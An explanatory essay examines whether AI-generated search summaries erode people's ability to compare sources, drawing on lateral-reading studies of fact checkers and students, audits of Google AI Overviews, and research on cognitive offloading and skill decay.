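# Do AI-Generated Summaries Weaken the Skill of Comparing Sources?

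## What comparing sources means, and what an AI summary changes

Source comparison means checking a claim by consulting two or more independent sources. Search engines used to return a list of pages and let the reader choose among them, which gave people a regular occasion to compare. Google now puts an AI summary, an answer that a language model writes from retrieved pages, above many of those lists. Chatbots such as ChatGPT give this kind of answer without a list. Summaries contain mistakes, and a reader who never looks at another source has little chance of catching them. The concern is that summaries may weaken the habit and skill of comparing sources, which people need in order to use summaries safely.

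A reader who wants to know what a higher minimum wage does to prices might land on minimumwage.com. The site is polished, and one of its articles, "Denmark's Dollar Forty-One Menu", links to the New York Times and the Columbia Journalism Review. The article argues that Americans would have pricier food and fewer jobs if their country followed Denmark on wages. According to the About page, the site is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that describes the research it sponsors as nonpartisan. Neither that site nor the institute's own discloses that both are the work of Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Reading the site carefully is therefore not enough to decide whether to trust the article.

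### How fact checkers do it

This article was one of the tests in *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), which studied 45 people: 10 historians with doctorates and university posts, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford. The participants thought aloud as they worked on live websites, and the researchers recorded their screens. Participants could click on anything, leave the site and search as they normally would. Wineburg and McGrew expected all of them to do well. Wineburg told Stanford News that the group was "the opposite of a random sample" (*Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*).

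Participants had five minutes to evaluate minimumwage.com. Those who had not reached the Institute's website by then received a prompt to find out who was behind the site, and up to three more minutes. Six of the ten historians and four fifths of the students needed the prompt, but none of the fact checkers did.

| Group | Average time to find the Institute | Share who found Berman | Average time of those who found Berman |
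|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checkers | 51 s | 100% | 3 min 25 s |
| Historians | 3 min 40 s | 60% | 6 min |
| Students | 5 min 18 s | 40% | 6 min 59 s |

The steps of one fact checker, Checker A in the study, explain much of the difference. She looked at the article for six seconds, clicked on the About page and opened the Institute's own site in a new tab. She spent three seconds on its home page, then read the Institute's description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful". A little over half a minute in, she opened another tab and searched for the Institute's name. She passed over the first four results and chose the entry in SourceWatch, an online reference work on lobbying and public relations, which said that the Institute was one of several front groups of a PR firm. The entry quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the Institute and seen no evidence of an office.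 Checker A followed the footnote to a National Public Radio story and searched its text for the Institute's name to corroborate what she had just read. She reached her verdict after a little over two minutes and only then went back to the article, most of which she had never read.

The fact checkers visited six sites on average before they reached a conclusion, but the number of pages doesn't show how many independent sources they had. SourceWatch cited the radio story for the reporter's account, so Checker A's two pages on that point relied on the same witness. To judge whether sources are independent, a reader has to know where each of them got its information.

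Wineburg and McGrew call the method lateral reading, which means leaving a page soon after opening it to see what other sources say about its author and claims. Most of the historians and students instead read vertically, moving up and down the site and judging it by its look and wording. Trying to check other sources did not always work. Historian K opened a new tab after a minute to look into minimumwage.com, but she searched only for the name, typed with a space, and got a page of results from the organization she was investigating. A second search also failed, and she went back to reading the site.

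In another task, participants judged two articles on school bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five of the historians would not say that either was better, and 60 percent of the students preferred the College's. Seven historians took the list of references under the College's article as a sign of quality. AI summaries also come with references, which can reassure readers who never open them.

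In the third task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal bill of nine schoolchildren who sued California over teacher tenure. (It was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.) Students were the fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 1 second for historians and 2 minutes 8 seconds for fact checkers. But 15 of the 25 students either missed the name or found it only in questionable sources. On a scale from 0 to 4 that rewarded confirmation from reputable sources, fact checkers averaged 3.6, historians 2.4 and students 2.3. One fact checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the snippets on the results page before choosing which link to open, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. Good checking sometimes takes longer, so people in a hurry have some reason to skip it.

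The study shows what skilled comparison looks like, but not how common the skill is. The fact checkers were doing something close to their daily job. Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact checkers did, and Wineburg and McGrew accept that a larger sample might have given different results. The participants also knew that their task was to evaluate a website, and most people don't search with that in mind. The same Stanford group's tests of school and college students, most of whom did badly, are better evidence about ordinary users. The group, now the Digital Inquiry Group, calls the wider competence civic online reasoning. In *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, Breakstone defines it as the ability to search effectively for and evaluate social and political information online.

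### How an AI summary comes about

Producing an AI summary takes five steps: query, retrieval, selection, composition and citation. Google has described these steps for its AI Overviews, and chatbots with web search work in broadly similar ways.

Google explains in its guide for website owners that if someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, its model generates related searches, such as one for the best herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals. Not every query leads to a summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google returned a summary for 13.7 percent of 55,393 trending queries sent in March and April 2026, and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions.

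Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve pages from its index, and only some of this material is used for the answer. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight references per summary. They also found that 29.8 percent of the cited domains were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so a reader who practised click restraint on that page would not have seen them. Studies disagree about whether the selection is a good one. Among sites with a credibility score, Xu and colleagues found that those cited in summaries averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for those in the first-page results. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) used a different rating and an earlier set of queries, and found that summaries drew on fewer highly credible sources than ordinary search did.

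An AI summary may also cite only some of the pages behind it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compares the relevant pages that AI search systems visited with the pages they cited. Perplexity's Sonar model visited many more relevant pages than it cited. The logs of OpenAI's GPT-4o showed almost no gap, but apparently because they listed only the cited pages. Newer models may behave differently. When a system does not cite a page it visited, the reader cannot tell from the answer that the page was considered.

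A customized version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the summaries. Google acknowledges in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that the model may misinterpret a page or miss its context. It adds that answers in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, may take one side of a question when most of the web does. Xu and colleagues measured how closely the summaries follow their sources. They broke the summaries into 98,020 single claims and had another language model check each claim against the cited pages. They found that 11.0 percent of the claims lacked proper support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0 percent of all claims, though some of these may have had support in social media posts and videos, which the researchers left out. Another 2.7 percent contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4 percent the cited pages contradicted each other.

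That last group is small, but it is the most relevant to comparing sources. One summary gave 2024 as the year of Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, as Netflix did, while the Hollywood Reporter gave 2023. A reader with both pages open would have seen the disagreement and perhaps looked further, but the summary showed only one date.

Finally, the system attaches links to pages that support the text. Budaraju (2026) announced changes to Google's links in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*, the changes put more links next to the sentences they support and add previews on desktop computers. Both changes should make checking easier. But a link looks the same whether or not the page behind it supports the sentence, a problem that *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*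 (2026) documents for answers that cite videos. A reader can search a web page for a phrase in seconds, but checking a video may mean skimming an hour of footage. YouTube was the most cited site in Xu and colleagues' sample.

### What remains for the reader

The table sets the fact checkers' routine beside the way an AI summary divides the same work.

| Step in comparing sources | What the fact checkers did | Who does it with an AI summary |
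|---|---|---|
| Wording the search | Searched for the organization by name and adjusted the terms | The system, which adds searches of its own |
| Choosing pages | Scanned the results and skipped some | The system, out of the reader's sight |
| Finding out who is behind a page | Left the page and looked up its owner | Ranking systems estimate quality out of sight; the reader must ask about the owner |
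| Weighing sources that disagree | Preferred press reports to partisan sites | The system, sometimes without a sign that they disagreed |
| Confirming that a page supports the claim | Searched the page for the relevant name | The reader, with the help of a link |
| Judging whether sources are independent | Followed citations back to their origin | The reader |

The effect on the person with the minimum wage question depends on what she types. If she asks how higher wages affect food prices, the Institute's argument may reach her as one sentence in a fluent paragraph. The site appears only as a small link, and little prompts her to wonder who runs it. If she asks who is behind minimumwage.com, a summary may give her within seconds the name that took the average fact checker more than three minutes to find. She is then reading laterally with an AI's help, but she had to think of the question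 first. Google leaves the last comparison to her, warning on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advising users to check important information in more than one place.

### Three meanings of erosion

The claim that summaries erode source comparison can mean that people compare sources less, feel less inclined to, or do it less well when they try. The Stanford sessions show that these can occur separately. In the first five minutes, 80 percent of the students spent no time investigating who was behind minimumwage.com, so little comparing took place. The group took an average of 5 minutes 18 seconds to reach the Institute, which suggests that many found it fairly soon after someone told them to look, and that the obstacle had been inclination. Most never got from the Institute to Berman, more likely because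 they lacked the ability than the inclination, though the time limit may have stopped some. Ability was also the obstacle for Historian K, who was willing to check but did not know how.

Browsing records can help show whether people compare sources less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found that people clicked a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Summaries appear on different queries from those that get only links, so establishing whether they cause the difference requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to see summaries or not. Fewer clicks also don't necessarily mean less comparison, since someone who used to open one page and now opens none was not comparing sources before. Measuring comparison requires counting how often people consult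 two or more independent sources on the same claim, which ordinary click counts do not record.

A weaker inclination means that a person who could compare sources, and has good reason to, no longer bothers. Fewer checks alone do not establish this, because skipping a check can be sensible when a tool is usually right. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models the decision. He expresses the reliability that a person sees in an AI assistant as

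(κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability the person expects at the start, n is the number of answers seen, m is the number that proved right, and κ is the weight of the starting expectation, measured in answers. Suppose someone starts at 90 percent, gives that expectation the weight of ten answers, and then sees ten correct answers. The estimate rises to (9 + 10) / 20, or 95 percent. In the model, people are less likely to check as this estimate rises and as checking takes more effort, and more likely to check as their confidence in their own judgment grows. If nobody can complete the task without checking, the assistant's reliability makes no difference.

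Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, and he assumes that people receive a correct explanation after every claim, which search engines don't provide. A searcher who misses an error will presumably count it as a success, so her estimate will drift too high. The model is still useful for deciding what to look for. If long-term users of summaries start checking again as soon as the stakes rise or errors come to light, they have adapted to a tool. If they still check less than comparable non-users under those conditions, with the same web access and no prompting, their inclination to check has weakened. Their ability could weaken too, since in Trattner's theory each check strengthens a person's hold on the rule it applies, but that link is a hypothesis.

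Loss of ability is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out what a test requires. Participants must judge new claims, because they may remember the answers to familiar ones. They must do this without the AI and after a delay, for example one to two weeks. The test also needs a comparison group that spent the practice period differently. If the test is meant to measure source comparison, participants should keep access to the ordinary web, since a closed-book test measures something else.

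A drop in performance when the AI is taken away does not meet this standard, because people with a good assistant do better than people without one from the first day of use, before any skill could have faded. Trattner illustrates this with invented numbers. In a later test without the AI, accuracy is 70 percent both for people who practised with it and for people who practised unaided, and 60 percent for people who did not practise. Having the AI at hand adds 20 points. Taking it away therefore lowers its users' accuracy by 20 points, even though they learned as much as the unaided group. If they had scored below that group, it would show only that they had learned less. To show that they had lost skill, researchers would also need a comparable measurement from before those people began using the AI.

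There are three main views of how AI summaries affect the skill of comparing sources. The first is that ready-made answers weaken it, and Aral and colleagues come close to this view when they warn of "answer-first habits" among billions of users. The second is that most people had little of the skill to lose, and the third is that AI can do the comparing for them. The disagreement is largely about facts: whether people still open and compare sources, whether they notice when a summary is wrong, whether their ability falls when the AI is taken away, and whether design or teaching can preserve source checking.

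## The view that ready-made answers wear the skill away

Aral and colleagues argue firmly that the web taught billions of people to find their way by choosing among sources, and that AI search now "retrains them to trust a synthesis". They call the older discipline triangulation: opening several tabs, comparing claims, looking for the author's credentials and checking dates. They argue that it was "baked into the mechanics of search", so people practised it without deciding to. A summary at the top of the page gives a reader an answer before she has chosen anything, and she needs spare time or some doubt to go further.

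Jin Ho Yun, a marketing researcher, ran a series of experiments on the subject with Shiri Melumad. In New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025), he says that "traditional search forces you to pose queries, compare sources and synthesize," whereas language models replace that effort with a single summary.

The argument applies even to good summaries, and it may get stronger as they improve, because a reader who rarely meets a mistake has little reason to check, and so gets little practice for the times when she should. This is an old problem in research on automation. Trattner cites Bainbridge's 1983 work for the point that automation can make a process safer while taking away the operator's chances to keep up the skill. Aral and colleagues also warn that once billions of people expect the answer first, publishers, platforms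 and policymakers will reorganize around that expectation, which would make the older way of searching hard to bring back.

### From the first answer to the lost skill

The view depends on four linked claims: people get the answer first, they therefore search less, they then get less practice at comparing sources, and without practice the skill fades or never forms. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

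The AI-generated answer often appears first on the results page. Aral and colleagues sent Google the same queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share that returned an AI Overview in the United States rose from 42 to 67 percent. Most of their queries came from collections of questions, which bring up summaries more often than other searches do. They also expect readers to give a summary more authority because of its position, since people already favour whatever is at the top of a list. The second, third and fourth sources then have little chance of changing a reader's mind.

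There is good evidence that people search less when they have ready-made answers. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used browsing records from 2022 and 2023 and found that online searches fell gradually after people started using language models, which suggests that users needed time to learn what the tools could do. In two randomized experiments cited by Aral and colleagues, people who searched with a language model made fewer queries and finished in half the time. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) studies the same question for AI Overviews with a field experiment.

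It is much less certain that people get less practice at comparing. A person can search less and compare just as much, for instance by giving a chatbot the simple questions and keeping the browser for the difficult ones. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that people who adopted chatbots visited more distinct websites, which doesn't fit the chain. This doesn't show that they compared more, though, because the extra sites may concern different subjects. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026), an eye-tracking study of source checking, says cautiously that the convenience of AI retrieval "may compress browsing, comparison, and verification". Aral and colleagues write more boldly that AI search "collapses scrutiny", but in the same paper they list whether it reduces verification as a question that needs randomized experiments.

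The claim that skills need practice comes from over a century of research in psychology. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills such as arithmetic and flying an aeroplane, which people learn to do a task well, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Comparing sources, which the Stanford fact checkers do in their daily work, also fits this description of a skill.

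Because people acquire skills through practice, Cash and colleagues expect that handing the practice to an AI will "almost certainly" impair learning. They are less sure that existing skills will decay. Their examples of tests after AI use come from school mathematics and colonoscopy, so applying them to source comparison is an extrapolation. They also see less danger to basic abilities, which barely respond even to deliberate training, so in their view a person could become worse at checking claims without becoming less intelligent.

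Children raise a different problem, because they may not have the skill yet. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary by the leader of the think tank's task force on AI and education, argues that young people who routinely use AI for schoolwork are skipping the process of developing skills rather than handing over skills they already have, so "cognitive decline" is the wrong name for the risk. Melumad similarly fears that students and people early in their careers may never develop the habit of deep research before AI becomes their default, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026).

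The word "stunting" is an analogy with physical growth, which doctors track against norms for a child's age. The commentary leaves open whether any existing test could track the effects of AI on thinking in the same way. The difference between a skill that fades and one that never forms matters for research on source comparison, because a teenager who has always had summaries has no earlier, higher level of skill to measure a decline from. Researchers would have to compare her with similar teenagers who used AI less.

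Psychology therefore supports the claims that people do less work when an answer is ready and that skills weaken without use. But the view also depends on the conjecture that ordinary searching gave people enough practice comparing sources to build or maintain the skill, and that summaries have taken much of this practice away.

### Experiments on offloading before chatbots

Psychologists call using an outside aid, such as a notebook or a search engine, to reduce mental work cognitive offloading. The best-known experiments on offloading to computers are about memory. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had participants type 40 trivia statements into a computer, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later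 recalled more of them.

Another of the paper's four studies found that people remembered where to find information better than they remembered the information itself. Columbia University's *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google* explains this as transactive memory, in which people treat the internet as an external store of memories that they know how to access.

The paper's first experiment has the poorest replication record of any part of it. Participants answered difficult trivia questions and then took a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word while trying to ignore its meaning. They were slower when the words related to the internet, and Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer automatically brings the internet to mind. A large replication project failed to reproduce the effect in two attempts published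 in 2018. Sparrow objected to their design. Hesselmann then tried a design closer to the original but found no conclusive evidence for the effect (*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, 2020).

These failures do not concern the experiment with the saved and erased statements, but there are reasons for caution about it too. *The Psychologist* pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend. *Smartphones and Cognition* (2017), a review, called the study highly influential but said there was limited evidence that mobile devices affect memory and knowledge.

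Participants in the experiment who expected the computer to erase their typing made the effort to remember it and remembered more, a result the practice-loss view tends to overlook. Changing what people expected was enough to change how much they remembered within a single session. This looks like a sensible adjustment to a tool rather than damage to memory, and people may adjust their source checking in the same way.

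In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil studied how searching the internet affects people's sense of their own knowledge. Some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others did without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects that nobody had looked up. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. Over nine experiments, the researchers concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge in their own heads.

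This result can support the practice-loss view, because people who overrate what they know may see little need to check it. But ordinary search caused the overrating, even though it is supposed to have taught people discipline. The effect may also differ with chatbots. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* suggests that a search engine can feel like part of oneself, since the user follows her own train of thought from link to link, while a chatbot is more like an oracle she consults. If so, chatbot users might be less likely to mistake the answer for their own knowledge, though they could still trust it too much.

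Neither experiment involved a skill that people had built up over years. The usual example of such a skill is flying an airliner. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much of the automation was on, introduced system failures and graded the pilots' performance. They also asked the pilots during the flights what they were thinking about.

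According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to last once learned well, while a cognitive skill "requires you to stop and think about the situation".

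Comparing sources depends almost entirely on skills of this second, cognitive kind. A reader has to notice that a question about ownership arises, think of a search that might settle it and judge the results. If the analogy with pilots holds, these skills are at risk, while the ability to click and type will survive. The mind-wandering result also suggests that automation does less harm to people who keep track of what it is doing.

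The analogy has limits. Trattner cites the study as evidence that skills degrade when people rarely practise them, but the study has no simulator scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation. Its results show which skills were weak and are consistent with disuse as the cause, but they don't measure a decline. The sample of sixteen pilots is also small. Finally, airlines train pilots to a high standard before letting them supervise an autopilot, whereas most people have had no comparable training in checking sources.

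### Melumad and Yun's experiments

Melumad and Yun came closer to this question by comparing AI summaries directly with web links. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) reports their seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes the design that most of the experiments shared. Participants had to learn about an everyday topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. The researchers randomly assigned them to use a language model or a standard Google search, and let them prompt or search for as long as they liked. Participants then wrote advice to a friend based on what they had learned.

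Four of the comparisons matter most here. Hedrih (2026) gives the sizes of the two largest in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. The figure for the comparison with AI Overviews comes from a New York Times article quoted in a forum post, *AI and "brain rot," OED's 2024 word of the year*.

| Summary group | Links group | Participants | Purpose of the comparison |
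|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Google search | 1,104 | To compare the two tools in free use |
| One ChatGPT-style summary | A set of linked websites | 1,979 | To give both groups identical facts |
| Google's AI Overview | Ordinary Google results | 250 | To keep both groups on the same platform |
| ChatGPT with links to sources | Google search | About 800 | To see whether links remove the difference |

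In the free comparison, people who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other participants' advice. Readers who did not know which tool the writer had used found such advice less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to adopt it.

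The difference could have arisen because ChatGPT showed people less information. Melumad and Yun therefore limited participants to a single query and gave everyone the same prepared facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary. The difference remained, as it did when both groups used Google to write advice on leading a healthier life, one with its AI Overview and the other with ordinary results. That experiment is the closest to how people use Google now. Melumad attributes the results to "friction": people who use links have to move between pages, interpret them and put the information together themselves, which gives them a deeper understanding.

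In the experiment most relevant to source checking, participants used a version of ChatGPT that included live web links with its answers. Only about one in four clicked on any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. Even with the links available, the ChatGPT users had shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google, and Melumad concludes that a summary left them unmotivated to dig deeper.

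These results support the early part of the chain. A ready-made summary reduces the effort that people put into gathering and combining information, even when the facts, or the search platform, are the same. But Melumad and Yun measured the depth of people's knowledge, not whether they caught errors. A participant could write thin advice about tomatoes and still spot a false claim about them, or write detailed advice from three websites that had copied the same mistake. Knowing more about a subject probably helps people notice when a summary is wrong, but these experiments did not test that.

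They also didn't test whether a skill had faded. Participants learned about a topic and wrote about it in the same session, without the later test on new claims that Trattner calls for. The low rate of clicking shows how people behaved in that session, and perhaps what they were inclined to do, but it can't show that those who ignored the links couldn't use them well.

If searching the web makes people overrate their own knowledge, as the findings of Fisher, Goddu and Keil suggest, inflated ratings in the links group may explain some of the gap in how much participants said they had learned. The advice they wrote is better evidence, because independent readers judged it without knowing how the writer had searched. Hedrih points out that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so people with a real stake in the result might behave differently. The later experiments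 partly reduce this doubt, because the difference also appeared with topics that mattered to participants personally.

### Does offloading free effort for something else?

The main objection to the practice-loss view is that mental effort is limited, so letting a tool do some of the work leaves more effort for other things. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Storm and Stone had participants study a file of words and then a second file. Participants who saved the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second. If this objection is right, the people in Sparrow's experiment who forgot the saved trivia lost nothing they needed and kept their memory free for other material. Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) likewise treats offloading as an ordinary part of thinking, with benefits as well as drawbacks.

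Applied to summaries, the objection is that a person who gets a quick answer about lawn weeds can spend the time she saves on something more important, perhaps comparing sources on a medical treatment. Someone who checks ten trivial facts a day may be practising a skill, but that is not obviously a good use of her time.

A reply is that people don't automatically put the saved effort into understanding the same subject better. Melumad and Yun's participants could keep asking questions after the first summary, yet they spent less time learning and then less time writing. This is only a partial answer, because a single session cannot show what people do with the time they save over a day or a year.

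A stronger reply is that people can safely forget what they have stored only if they will get it back intact. Storm and Stone found that saving the first file no longer helped when participants had reason to think that the computer might not save it reliably. AI summaries are less dependable than a saved file. Xu and colleagues found that about one claim in nine lacked proper support in the cited pages. Readers usually can't tell from the summary which claims those are. People can use a calculator for years without practising long division because its answers rarely need checking. But checking an AI summary requires comparing sources, which is the skill that the summary lets people stop practising.

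This reply does not justify giving up summaries, and few people who hold the view want that. Cash and colleagues stress that the effect depends on how much of the work a person hands over. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on Melumad and Yun's results for Science News Explores, thinks people could get some of the benefits of web search by following a chatbot's links or checking its facts. He thinks the research shows only that people don't naturally use the tools as well as they could.

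Aral and colleagues propose a "two-click rule" for decisions about health, money, law and civic life, which asks people to open at least two primary sources behind any AI answer. The rule is meant to preserve some practice where mistakes do the most harm, on the assumption that people will offload most questions. But two pages can rely on the same witness, as Checker A's did, and a reader who has never learned to trace a footnote can follow the rule every time and still mistake one source for two.

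## The view that most people had little skill to lose

AI summaries can weaken a skill only in people who have it. If few people compared sources well before summaries appeared, most had little skill to lose, and much of what looks like damage from AI is a weakness that already existed. This is an objection to the most doubtful assumption of the practice-loss view, that ordinary searching taught people to compare sources.

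Most of the evidence comes from the Stanford group that studied the fact checkers, then called the Stanford History Education Group. Its researchers tested students before ChatGPT existed and concluded from the poor results that schools should teach the skill. Their data also support the inference that AI has little skill to erode, though the researchers do not make that argument.

### How students did before AI summaries

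The Stanford History Education Group's *Evaluating Information* (2016) covers 7,804 responses to 56 tasks, collected in 12 states between January 2015 and June 2016. The schools ranged from inner-city Los Angeles schools with few resources to well-funded schools outside Minneapolis, and the six universities ranged from Stanford to large state institutions. The researchers wanted to set a standard that most students could meet. They rejected some ideas for tasks as too easy, until the first results shocked them.

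One task used minimumwage.com, the site from the fact checker study. Only 9 percent of high school students in an advanced history course and 7 percent of college students worked out that a Washington lobbyist was behind it. The researchers suggested spending about ten minutes but set no limit, so time pressure explains little. A search for the Institute's name and the word "funding" would have brought up an exposé in Salon, but most students never left the site. The Stanford undergraduates in the fact checker study did better, perhaps partly because most of them received a prompt.

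Another task tested whether 170 high school students would ask where a picture came from. They saw a photograph of strangely shaped daisies on Imgur, a photo-sharing site, where an anonymous user had blamed "nuclear birth defects" from the Fukushima disaster. Fewer than 20 percent questioned the source of the post or the picture. Nearly 40 percent called it strong evidence about conditions near the power plant, and a quarter rejected it only because it didn't show other plants or animals. Well before AI summaries supplied links with their claims, more than half of the undergraduates interviewed about a tweet on gun control didn't open the link in it.

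The group had found many of its schools through its own network of teachers, so the results might not have held for the whole country. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore tested 3,446 students who matched the national high school population demographically. The students had six tasks and a live internet connection. The Stanford History Education Group's summary of the study, also titled *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, reports that the tests took place between June 2018 and May 2019 and that 90 percent of students received no credit on four of the six tasks.

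The Almanac's *In the age of fake news, Stanford study finds high schoolers unskilled* (2019) describes a task in which students judged whether a video was strong evidence of voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The grainy video accompanied a Facebook post suggesting that only Democrats get caught committing voter fraud. It showed poll workers stuffing ballots into bins, with captions placing the scenes in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Arizona. The footage was actually from Russia. Students could search the web, and a quick search would have turned up several articles exposing the trick, but 52 percent called the video strong evidence and only three students found out where it came from.

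The figure of three students makes the result look worse than it was. A student could reject the video without tracing it, because an anonymous post is poor proof of where someone filmed a scene. Nearly half of the students did not call the video strong evidence.

The task about co2science.org, a climate change website, is a better measure of source comparison. The site promises to "disseminate factual reports", but the group that runs it has taken money from fossil fuel companies, and 96 percent of the students did not find the connection. The News Literacy Project's *Study* reports that fewer than 2 percent of the answers received the top rating. If at most 4 percent of students succeed before AI summaries arrive, the success rate can fall by no more than 4 percentage points afterwards.

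Some students had learned misleading rules for judging sources. Breakstone says in the Stanford History Education Group's *National Study of High School Students' Digital Skills Paints Worrying Portrait* that students "did what they've been taught to do". *Measuring what matters*, a study of ninth graders in the 2021–22 school year, gives an example. In one version of a multiple-choice question, students chose between two starting points for research on gun control: a Wikipedia entry with more than 200 linked citations, and a personal page on Duke University's website that reproduced a National Rifle Association leaflet. Only 6 percent picked the answer with the right reasoning about both. Forty percent picked one that said Wikipedia is never useful and that a web address ending in .edu is a reliable sign of quality.

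These tests are limited as evidence about the public because they covered American students, used material mostly about politics and public affairs, and gave students little personal reason to get the answer right. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, describe earlier research suggesting that people put more effort into checking when accuracy matters to them. A teenager who rushes through a school exercise might look more carefully before spending her own money. But the same paper cites evidence that adults, too, rarely search when they have the chance to verify something.

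### Searching can make people believe false stories

The Stanford tests mostly showed people failing to look beyond the page in front of them. But in five experiments between 2019 and 2021, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that searching online to evaluate false news made people more likely to believe it (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023).

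The researchers gave people in the United States popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, and asked whether the central claim of each was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct one. In two experiments, they compared separate groups of participants. In the other three, participants judged an article, searched online and then judged it again.

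| Study | False or misleading articles | Comparison | Rise in the share calling them true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 48 hours old | A group with encouragement to search and a group without | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Less than 48 hours old | The same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Those from study 2, at least three months later | The same people before and after searching | 6.6 points |
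| 4 | On COVID-19, less than 72 hours old | The same people before and after searching | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Less than 72 hours old | A group that had to search on Google and a group that did not | 10.7 points |

In study 1 the rise was 19 percent, which implies that roughly three in ten people believed a false article when they were not encouraged to search. In study 2, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed an article switched the other way.

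Aslett and colleagues think poor search results are the likely cause. Reliable outlets often ignore a false story, at least at first, while unreliable ones copy it from each other. A person who searches for the story can then land in what researchers call a data void, where few or no pages contradict it and the several that seem to confirm it are not independent sources.

In study 5, a browser extension recorded the search results that people saw. Among those searching about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15 percent of those searching about a true one. People who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who did not search. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it than people who did not search. The researchers did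 not assign people to good or bad results, so differences between the people may explain part of this pattern.

The wording of a search made a large difference to its results. About 9 percent of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77 percent of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other queries. One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among searches about the famine, 63 percent of those that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable source, while none of those without it did. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to copy the headline or address, so they also tended to get less reliable material to compare.

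The result does not mean that searching is harmful in general, because searching also raised belief in true articles. That rise was larger than the rise for false articles in studies 1 and 5, and smaller in the other three. Since people read far more true news than false, the overall effect depends on what they choose to look up. The fact checkers also often disagreed. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles that would still have been rated false if one fact checker had changed their rating, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

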